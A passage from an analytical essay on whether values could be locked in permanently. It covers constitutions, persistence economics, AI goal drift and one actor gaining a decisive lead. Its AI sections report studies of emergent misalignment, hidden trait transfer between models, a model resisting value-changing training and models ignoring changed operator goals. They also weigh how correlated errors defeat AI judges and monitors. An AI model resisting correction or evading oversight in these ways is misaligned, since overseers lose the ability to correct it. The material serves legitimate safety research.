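Thorstad infers that for most actions, large long-run effects are extremely improbable. In his illustration, an action's long-run effects follow a normal curve with a standard deviation equal to saving ten lives, so the chance of doing more good than saving fifty is below one in a million. He doesn't claim that a normal curve is always the right model, and for lock-in the shape of the curve is the main point in dispute. Someone who thinks a few events could settle the long-run future assigns a small probability to effects very far from the centre, and data on bombed cities can't rule that out.

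Cities also tend to recover from damage in a way that political orders may not. A good harbour keeps its value after an air raid, so people have a reason to rebuild there. The Second World War left Japan with a constitution drafted by American occupiers, which went unamended for its first 75 years. Thorstad himself says that the atomic bombings had other long-term effects, since they ended a major war.

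His argument for cancelling begins with a careless driver, who might kill the future founder of a world government but might equally kill her chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, and people still can't say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad adds that almost nobody has tested forecasts over centuries outside a few sciences. He borrows a model in which a forecaster starts with no view either way and should multiply any forecast by

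*D* = 1 / (1 + variance of the forecasting errors / variance of the true effects).

If the variance of the errors is 99 times that of the true effects, *D* is 1/100. A forecast that a policy will save a million lives should then raise the estimate of lives saved by only 10,000.

Permanent rule would refute the claim that the effects of our actions fade, but not the claim that their possible good and bad effects cancel out. Someone could be certain that this century will fix the future and still not know which policies would improve it. Thorstad gives the example of effective altruists who put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, but may instead have funded a company that will develop dangerous AI. The problem is less severe when outcomes are easier to rank, such as whether a sadist becomes world dictator, but people would still need to know which actions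 make that outcome less likely.

Thorstad accepts that a few decisions avoid both problems. One is the United States Congress's decision in the 1990s to fund a search for dangerous asteroids, which cost $70 million and has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Preventing extinction can have lasting effects, and astronomers can predict orbits well. He suggests the search might cost $7 for each expected future life saved, on a low estimate of 10 trillion future lives. That figure seems to leave out the rarity of such impacts, which happen about once every 600,000 years. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, though on his highest estimates of future lives the cost would still be far below a cent. Thorstad's conclusion is about most decisions, so lock-in could be another exception, but he puts the burden of proof on those who claim one.

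### Whether moral outlooks harden with age

MacAskill has compared history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot and then sets. His main example is China. During the Hundred Schools of Thought, before the first emperor unified the country in 221 BCE, Confucians competed with many rivals. The Han dynasty later favoured Confucianism, and MacAskill thinks that by the Song dynasty, which began in 960 CE, the culture had become much harder to change. The state examined its officials on Confucian texts until 1905.

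Confucian ideas had great influence for two thousand years, but they changed a good deal and were not always dominant. Emperor Wu, who ruled from 141 to 87 BCE, is traditionally credited with making Confucianism the official creed. The historian Liang Cai argues instead that Confucians were a powerless minority under him and rose only after a witchcraft scandal at the end of his reign had ruined powerful families. After the Han dynasty fell in 220 CE, China was divided for most of the next three and a half centuries, and Buddhism, a foreign religion, won over emperors and much of the population. Song thinkers then rebuilt Confucianism, partly in response to Buddhism.

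The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, offers a different explanation for the early variety. Historians also call the period of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period, and Renaissance Italy also combined constant war with new ideas. Schliesser thinks many values can coexist more easily where no empire rules, but he doesn't think this variety requires war. He faults MacAskill for giving institutions almost no role and treating technology as what determines whether values become fixed.

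The spread of Buddhism after the Han collapse fits Schliesser's account better than MacAskill's metaphor, because Chinese thought became more open again when the empire broke up. But this gives little reason to hope that nothing lasts, because if empires make values rigid, a world empire that never fell might keep them rigid forever.

Schliesser also objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how changeable a society is. MacAskill describes the present as a time when many moral views compete, yet elsewhere he writes of a single global culture. Technology need not narrow the range of values either, since the invention of writing greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. Schliesser also criticizes the premise in *AGI and Lock-in* that most of the world's powers might agree to set up a permanent institution, which he considers a utopian hope for world peace. This is a good objection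 to lock-in by agreement, but a country that became dominant through superior AI would not need its rivals' consent.

World religions have lasted longer than nearly any state. Buddhism is about 2,500 years old, Christianity 2,000 and Islam 1,400. Their scriptures have changed far less than the conduct their followers draw from them. The Catholic Church condemned lending at interest for centuries and now accepts it, and in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had denounced. These religions are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that survived. Manichaeism lasted for more than a thousand years and once had followers from the Roman Empire to China, but it has almost no followers today.

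### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are a better test than creeds because scholars can count the failures. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, made the first comprehensive study of how they end. According to the University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007), their project covers some 760 constitutions used since the American one took effect in 1789. The average lasted 16 years overall, about 10 in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. *Constitutions and Restaurants* (2010) reports a later count that put the overall average at 17. Published summaries of the 2009 book disagree about the median lifespan, with one giving 19 years and another nine.

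Many constitutions are still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last. Elkins and his colleagues therefore estimated the risk that a constitution would end at each age, among those that had survived to that age (*Are constitutions like marriage*, 2009). *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified ambitious leaders as a principal threat and found that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. Good design can reduce the risk substantially.

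The American constitution, which has lasted 237 years, is far outside this pattern. If half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years and the risk of ending is the same every year, the chance that a given constitution lasts 237 years is about 1 in 5,700, so a sample of 760 would probably contain none. Its survival suggests that some constitutions face a much lower risk than average.

The American founders disagreed about whether a constitution should last. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often, because the dead should not rule the living. John Adams predicted in 1787 that the new American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and warned that if they began badly, only an accident would correct them. The constitution has already lasted many times longer than Jefferson wanted, but only for a small part of the time Adams predicted.

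The US Constitution has also changed. The original text protected the slave trade until 1808, and an amendment abolished slavery in 1865. *Constitutions and Restaurants* notes that judges can overturn an interpretation everyone thought settled, even where the words stay the same. The historian Jill Lepore thinks the framers failed to design an amendment rule that was neither too easy nor too difficult. Bunk's *Is the Constitution ‘Dead, Dead, Dead’?* disputes this. If Lepore is right, the Constitution has lasted partly because it is hard to change, so its age is a poor measure of how far Americans still share the framers' values.

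A constitution can also end without any great change in values. Sweden replaced its 1809 constitution in 1974 and remained a democracy with a king.

Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments. In 1884, France barred any proposal to abolish its republican form of government. The republic ended in July 1940, when the French parliament handed full powers to Marshal Pétain after defeat by Germany. France's later constitutions restored the ban. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity and democracy in the same way. Those clauses have held for more than 75 years, although Germans could still replace the whole document. Such a clause has no force against people who control the army and no longer accept the constitution. An army of AI systems that obeyed only the constitution would remove that weakness, so the French failure is limited evidence about how well an AI-enforced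 clause would hold.

### Effects that economists trace across centuries

Some past events may have lasting effects that nobody intended. Between 1573 and 1812, Spanish officials in Peru and Bolivia forced villages in certain districts to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The economist Melissa Dell compared modern conditions just inside the boundary of those districts with conditions just outside it. She estimated that household consumption was about 25% lower inside, and that stunted growth among children was about six percentage points more common.

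Nico Voigtländer and Joachim Voth studied German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely there as in towns without medieval pogroms. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

These studies share a statistical problem with much of the field. Neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons, so 250 towns provide much less independent evidence than 250 unrelated cases would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated this by simulating towns on a map. They gave each town a "historical" and a "modern" value that were generated independently, but made nearby towns similar on each. An ordinary test counts a link as significant when its *t*-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) exceeds roughly 2, which should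 happen by chance about 5% of the time. With realistic clustering, it happened in 38% of the simulations. Keeping false alarms down to 5% would have required a threshold of 4.4.

The two economists then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They first added simple controls for geographical trends, such as a difference between north and south. The table gives some of the *p*-values, the probabilities of seeing links at least this strong if none exist.

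| Claimed link | Original *p*-value | With simple geographical trends |
|---|---|---|
| Forced mining labour and poverty in Peru | 0.001 | 0.321 |
| Technology in 1000 BCE and modern income | 0.002 | 0.829 |
| Use of the plough and women's roles today | Below 0.001 | 0.045 |
| African slave trade and modern income | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Medieval pogroms and Nazi-era persecution | 0.012 | 0.012 |

About a third of the 30 results lost significance at this step. Under the full procedure, which also accounts for the resemblance between neighbours, only two were significant at the 5% level and two more at 10%. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly had earlier applied three basic checks to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half.

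Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, defends the research in his survey *Persistence*. He concedes that misattribution and selective reporting are common, but he questions the validity of the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He wants researchers to find out when it breaks down. Conley and Kelly say they have not disproved any study. They tested a single regression from each, and an insignificant result may only mean that the data are too weak to measure a real effect.

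The same caution applies to the bombing studies that Thorstad cites, because researchers can fail to find a significant difference between regions even when one exists. He adds that most of the events with claimed long-run effects also had short-term effects of comparable importance. For example, the African slave trade killed and enslaved millions, and the plough greatly increased farm output. Such cases don't support the claim that an action's distant consequences usually matter far more than its immediate ones. But the fading of past effects is evidence against permanent influence only if the future resembles the past.

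### Four causes of past upheaval

An effect that is fading can still matter for ever if the world becomes fixed before the effect has gone. Suppose an effect halves every century, which is a loss of about 0.7% a year, and the world has a yearly chance *f* of entering a permanent order. On average, the share of the effect that becomes permanent is

*f* / (*f* + 0.007).

About 13% of the effect is permanent if *f* is 1 in 1,000, and about 1.4% if *f* is 1 in 10,000. If no permanent order is possible, none of the effect is permanent. MacAskill's hope that the American founders' values might outlast the rise of AI implies that *f* could soon be large. The wash-out objection therefore depends on whether upheaval will continue.

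None of the 324 premodern states that Scheffer and colleagues studied became permanent, which puts some limit on how likely permanence used to be. If each state had had an independent 1% chance of becoming permanent, the probability that all 324 would end would have been about 4%. If each had had a 1 in 1,000 chance, that probability would have been 72%. This limit applies only to states run by human beings.

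Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, because the main causes of instability could disappear. The causes they discuss are foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal revolt.

Foreigners ended Hitler's Reich and the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A unified world would have no foreigners. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a world government has been technologically feasible only recently, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. But removing outsiders would not be enough to make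 a regime last, because its own people can overthrow it. In 1644, Chinese rebels captured Beijing and ended the Ming dynasty's rule there before the Manchus arrived and replaced the rebels.

An end to ageing would slow the turnover of opinion in democracies as well as in dictatorships, but it is uncertain how much stability this would add. Sandberg estimates that it would give the average dictator four extra years, which suggests the effect would be small. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* supports the same conclusion by observing that nations and firms change their values even though they have no natural lifespan.

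New technology has favoured some values over others. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Technological maturity would end such shocks. The report argues that dominance could end them sooner, because no invention would give a weak faction enough of an advantage over its rulers to overpower them.

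Printing is a difficult case for that argument. The Catholic Church was dominant in western Europe in 1517, and Protestants, helped by printing, first gained ground by persuading some of the princes it relied on for support, not by defeating it in battle. Military and economic dominance gives rulers little protection against an idea that converts their own side, so for their values to stay locked in, their AI systems would also have to be immune to persuasion.

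Internal revolt is the cause of collapse that AI would most plausibly remove, provided that AI soldiers and officials are loyal. But protection against persuasion also depends on AI loyalty, so if that failed, an order could lose both protections at once.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that their list of causes is not exhaustive, and it omits a ruler's change of mind. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan spent years giving up his powers, though many of his subjects wanted him to keep them. He abdicated in 2006 at the age of 51, without being forced out by invasion or revolt, and Bhutan held its first parliamentary elections soon afterwards. An order run by AI systems would need a way to keep those systems from changing their minds as he did, which is a problem no past state has had to solve.

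## Can the goals of AI systems be kept from drifting?

An exact copy of an AI system starts with the same goals as the original, but it may lose them as it learns. Much of the case that a political order could last a million years depends on whether engineers can prevent this. If systems stored their goals separately from what they learned, an institution would hardly need the resets, supervisors and votes that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. Current language models don't seem to work that way. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers together, and nobody has found a separate list of goals inside them.

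Keeping goals stable involves four problems, and solving one doesn't solve the others. The table gives examples for a system meant to protect free elections.

| Problem | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Giving the system the intended goal | It learns to protect the governing party, which won every election in its training examples |
| Keeping the goal while learning | Long experience of crises leads it to put order before voting |
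| Applying the goal when concepts change | It has to decide whether a thousand copies of one digital person get a thousand votes |
| Passing the goal to a successor | Its replacement repeats its past rulings but decides new cases differently |

### Giving a system the intended goal

Training can teach a system far more than its developers intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with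 none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Flawed code alone doesn't seem to cause this, because the same answers had no similar effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the training examples affects how a model behaves. If so, a mistake in one narrow part of an AI official's training could affect its behavior in every other part of its job.

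The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If *r* is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ the share afterwards, their score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

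so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer is now bad. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size.

The two most recent models had the lowest scores, but this may not mean that developers are solving the problem. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which could explain why its behaviour barely changed. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

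Developers may be able to block the effect from inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern in the model's internal activity. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment. This is encouraging for efforts to inspect an AI system's loyalty directly. However, Domingues and colleagues cite research in which other remedies only hid the problem, so that models passed the standard tests but misbehaved in certain contexts.

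### Keeping a goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models drift from a goal they have clearly been given. Four models each managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. No stock served both goals. Emails and news reports then pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that went to stocks serving the assigned goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in the run with it. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

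When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the models to pursue only their assigned goal and completely ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, the models had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, though it was sometimes slow to sell what it already held. The drift seemed to come mainly from models continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared.

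Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues reran the trading simulation, and every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a test in which AI agents spend hours building video games, three recent models were still working on the assigned game in 96% to 100% of the steps that an AI reviewer sampled. They sometimes departed from their original plans, but mostly to do extra work that had been approved later.

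These experiments tested goals written into a model's instructions, without changing its parameters. A system that governed for centuries would probably need further training as the world changed. Experiments on emergent misalignment are a better guide to the effects of further training, and their results are much less reassuring. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* offers a reason for hope: if a system already aims at almost exactly what its training rewards, it is unclear why further training would change its goals. But this helps only if the first training succeeded and later training rewards the same thing.

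### When concepts change

Even a perfectly preserved goal can stop being clearly defined when an agent adopts a new picture of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for this problem. In its example, an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new theory may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it has to work out what its goal now requires.

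De Blanc tried to translate goals automatically. Suppose *U* gives the value of each state in the old picture, and φ matches each state in the new picture with one or more old ones. The value of a new state *x* is then *U*(φ(*x*)), averaged if there are several matches. His program searched for the φ that made the two pictures' predictions agree as closely as possible.

He tested it on an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor of four squares. The agent then discovered that the corridor had five. The program matched the old ends with the new ends, so the agent still went to the right-hand end. But it matched the new middle square about equally with the old second and third squares. If the goal had been to stay out of the right-hand half, the middle square would have counted as half forbidden, and the original goal would not have determined whether the agent should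 enter it.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it was impractical for large models of the world. He also considered defining goals in terms of an agent's sensory signals, which remain the same whatever theory the agent adopts. But the agent might then manipulate the signals instead of changing the world.

Political ideals are vague, so an institution might ask AI interpreters what its founders would have wanted. According to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), the judgments that language models derive from a person's description of their preferences can conflict with one another. Even consistent judgments might misrepresent the person, and after the founders died, nobody could ask them whether the interpreters' answers were right.

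### Passing goals to a successor

An order that lasted millions of years would probably replace its AI systems many times. Developers already train new models on the output of older ones, and this can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. When the teacher had emergent misalignment, about 10% of the student's answers were misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

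This happened almost only when teacher and student had the same or a closely matched base model, the version before fine-tuning. An institution that always built on one base model might therefore pass on its values easily, along with any hidden flaws. If it switched to a new design, it would leave some of those flaws behind but would have to teach the values again, with all the difficulties of giving a system its goals for the first time.

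Written records can also pass on mistakes. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the trading simulation from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when they worked alone, but they continued GPT-4o mini's drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted the drift consistently across the trading experiments. An AI judge that studied its predecessors' rulings might repeat their errors in the same way.

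### Whether preferences become more consistent

A system with contradictory preferences has no definite set of values to preserve. One kind of contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would produce a cycle. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that cycles become much rarer as language models get larger, falling below 1% in the largest. Larger models' choices also fitted a single ranking of outcomes better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that more capable models were more consistent, but it inferred preferences from what models did instead of asking which outcome they preferred.

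A model's answers may be consistent and still be a poor guide to its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings for each of seven models that predicted about 94% of further choices, but it reports a gap between these preferences and how the models behave. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found that the same model could show very different values when answering multiple-choice questions than when carrying out tasks.

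A model could also have one perfectly consistent ranking before fine-tuning and a different one afterwards. So although these studies support the idea that capable AI systems will have definite values, they don't show that those values will last.

### Values that persist without anyone intending it

In 2024, researchers reported that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent training from changing its values, although nobody had told it to. Arike and colleagues note that advanced models might therefore have goals other than those in their instructions.

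Later experiments don't suggest that present models can reliably protect their values, since 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour. But a model can keep pursuing an old goal after its operator has given it a new one. Partway through a simulation, Menon and colleagues changed the models' instructions from maximising profits to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, and it was unclear whether they had missed the change or disregarded it.

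AI systems that keep their goals under pressure would make a permanent order easier to build. But if they had acquired the wrong goals, those goals would persist too, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents resistant to drift may be harder to correct. In the worst case, goals would be easy to change by accident during development and hard to change on purpose afterwards, so an order could lock in values that nobody, including its founders, had chosen.

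### Whether many systems can correct one another

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an institution can stay loyal even if some of its members drift, because it can reset them to a stored original, supervise them and take majority votes. Resetting should work well against the kind of drift in the trading simulation, since it removes the earlier actions that a model would imitate, but it cannot repair a flaw in the original.

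Checks for drift can also miss such a flaw. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which language models played people with assigned values. By a strict measure, only 1.9% to 6.4% of these characters changed their values during their conversations, depending on the model, yet the societies' distributions of values were distorted. The measure compared each character's values with those it showed in its first two conversations, so it could not detect values that were already wrong by then.

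Even a small share of shared errors makes a majority vote far less reliable. Suppose each of nine AI judges has a 1% chance of reaching a corrupted verdict. If some of those errors come from a flaw that corrupts all nine judges at once, the majority verdict is corrupted whenever that flaw takes effect.

| Share of each judge's errors that all nine have in common | Chance of a corrupted majority |
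|---|---|
| None | 1 in 80 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

The order would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if fewer than about 1 in 15,000 of the judges' errors were shared. This assumes that the judges make one decisive ruling a year and that a single corrupted ruling could end the order.

Present models probably share far more of their errors than that. Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that models built on the same base could inherit the same hidden flaw. Using models from several developers would help, since hidden traits rarely passed between unrelated models, and susceptibility to emergent misalignment varied greatly between models. But models from different developers are also alike in many ways. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites research in which different models' stated values agreed almost perfectly,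 much more closely than people's do. An institution therefore couldn't treat a unanimous verdict as nine separate confirmations, although agreement wouldn't prove error either, because judges who are all correct will also agree.

Supervisors have a similar weakness. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that testers might drift when they examine the material that corrupted another system, but it expects that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm. That would fail if all the testers had the same weakness, because none would be left to notice the problem.

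### From present models to systems that run a state

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still have no general standard for goal drift. Agents have to adapt their intermediate goals to circumstances, and it is often unclear when this becomes a change of objective. In a game-building test, testers can decide by checking the original request and any approved changes. But people would disagree about whether a government told to protect liberty had changed its objective, even if they could read every step of its reasoning.

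Short tests also reveal little about very small risks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs. If those runs were independent, they show with 95% confidence only that such drift occurs in fewer than about 1 in 80 runs. A political order would have even odds of lasting a million years if its yearly risk of failure were 1 in 1.4 million, but demonstrating a risk that low would take more than 4 million years of operation without a failure. Testers could instead run more than 4 million copies for a year, but they would miss any change that takes a century of experience to develop.

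Future systems may also work quite differently from language models that follow written instructions. Their goals might be easier to isolate and protect, or they might be better at recognising tests and hiding disloyalty.

Hanson expects artificial minds to change the way people and firms do. He would have reason to reconsider if a system kept learning for years, went through several changes of design, and still judged difficult, unfamiliar cases as it would have at the start. Evidence that a system's goals were stored separately from its knowledge would be an even stronger reason, because preserving the goals would then mainly require storing them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman should become less confident if emergent misalignment turns out to grow with capability, as Betley and colleagues' results suggest, or if AI judges from unrelated developers keep accepting the same bad arguments even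 when they receive the evidence in different ways.

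## Will one actor gain enough of a lead to rule?

AI systems whose goals never drifted could preserve a worldwide order only if most powers agreed to it or one actor became strong enough to impose it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls that strength a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If the actor used those advantages to dominate the world, the result would be a singleton, but it might choose not to.

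People who expect a singleton and people who expect several independent powers disagree mainly about whether a technological lead tends to grow or shrink. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that self-improving AI will turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. It also quotes Anthropic, which predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The rival "replacement doctrine" is the view that AI will take over much human work without letting any one power prevail over the rest.

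### How a small lead could become a large one

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between them never changes. A lead widens only if the larger one also grows at a faster percentage rate. A simple equation covers the possibilities:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^ε,

where *x* is an actor's size and ε measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If ε is 1, growth is exponential and a 10% lead stays at 10%. If ε is 0.5, growth slows down, and the lead falls below 2% by the time the smaller actor has grown 36-fold. If ε is 2, growth accelerates, and an actor that starts at *x*₀ reaches

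*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

In the equation, the leader becomes infinitely large just after time 0.9, so some physical limit would have to slow its growth before then. The ratio stays below two for most of the period and then rises sharply, so a modest early gap is poor evidence that the gap will stay modest.

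The follower reaches the leader's starting size at time 0.09 and then repeats the leader's path, so the delay between them never changes. If one unit of time is ten years, the follower is always about eleven months behind. If both eventually reach the same limit, the lead disappears once the follower gets there. Such a lead is decisive only if the leader uses it to do something the follower can't later undo.

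The equation also treats each actor as isolated. Copying, trade and theft would help the follower, and a shortage of chips or electricity could hold back the leader.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. After AGI, an economy could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce still more output. He expects this to accelerate growth, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to have a large effect on growth.

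The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73%.

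A leading country that stopped trading would suffer, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if the loss of trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. Davidson thinks a government might accept the loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because output would soon recover.

Davidson finds copying a more convincing objection. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so foreign factories would build many of the new machines. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest,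 but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, extending export controls on AI chips so that the bloc outgrows authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

Members of such a bloc might worry about being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop its own economy from splitting.

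Davidson considers it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, everyone else has about $400 trillion, and rivals take nine months to match its AI. If the company's stock could double every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. But he estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later judged the scenario more plausible because the nine months should start after a period of rapid software progress, when the company would have much better AI.

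### Whether followers could copy fast enough

A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks Davidson overestimates how easily others could copy the leader's technology. If that technology advanced at a hundred times the normal speed, human engineers elsewhere would need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Fewer secrets would also leak, because AI systems would have replaced most of the people who knew them.

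Davidson replied that other countries would have capable AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. The commenter answered that AI six months behind the leader's might do research about a hundred times more slowly. Davidson accepted that copying could then be too slow for followers to keep up. But he expects the rapid software progress to level off, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still needed many years to transform the economy, followers would have time to catch up. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the leader can build a dominant industry before its software advantage ends.

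Existing companies could slow the leader down. The Dutch firm ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, and it could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and deal with the second-best AI developer. The commenter expects a superintelligent system to get around such obstacles through hacking, bribery or a hostile takeover. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because the companies already guard against it, and thinks that replacing ASML by going to its suppliers would take many months.

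### Nuclear weapons and the limits of wealth

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that economic dominance might not allow a country to rule nuclear-armed states. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either.

To overcome a rival's deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications that control them, or intercept nearly every missile. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed these options in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are especially hard to find, and a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even if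 the chance for each were 99%, at least one submarine would survive about one time in ten.

A breakthrough that revealed every submarine at once would improve the odds of a successful first strike, but a president would have to rely on it without a full test. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If it did, 20 years of ordinary progress would take two. The attacker would still have to build and deploy its sensors, and the defender could use decoys and jamming.

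Davidson agreed that he should have addressed nuclear weapons. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a technological lead that would probably let it eventually overcome a rival's deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could weaken deterrence.

Even a secure deterrent would protect a country's territory better than its share of the future. A government might credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but the threat would be less credible against a rival that was only building collectors in space to claim the Sun's energy.

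### Rivals who act first

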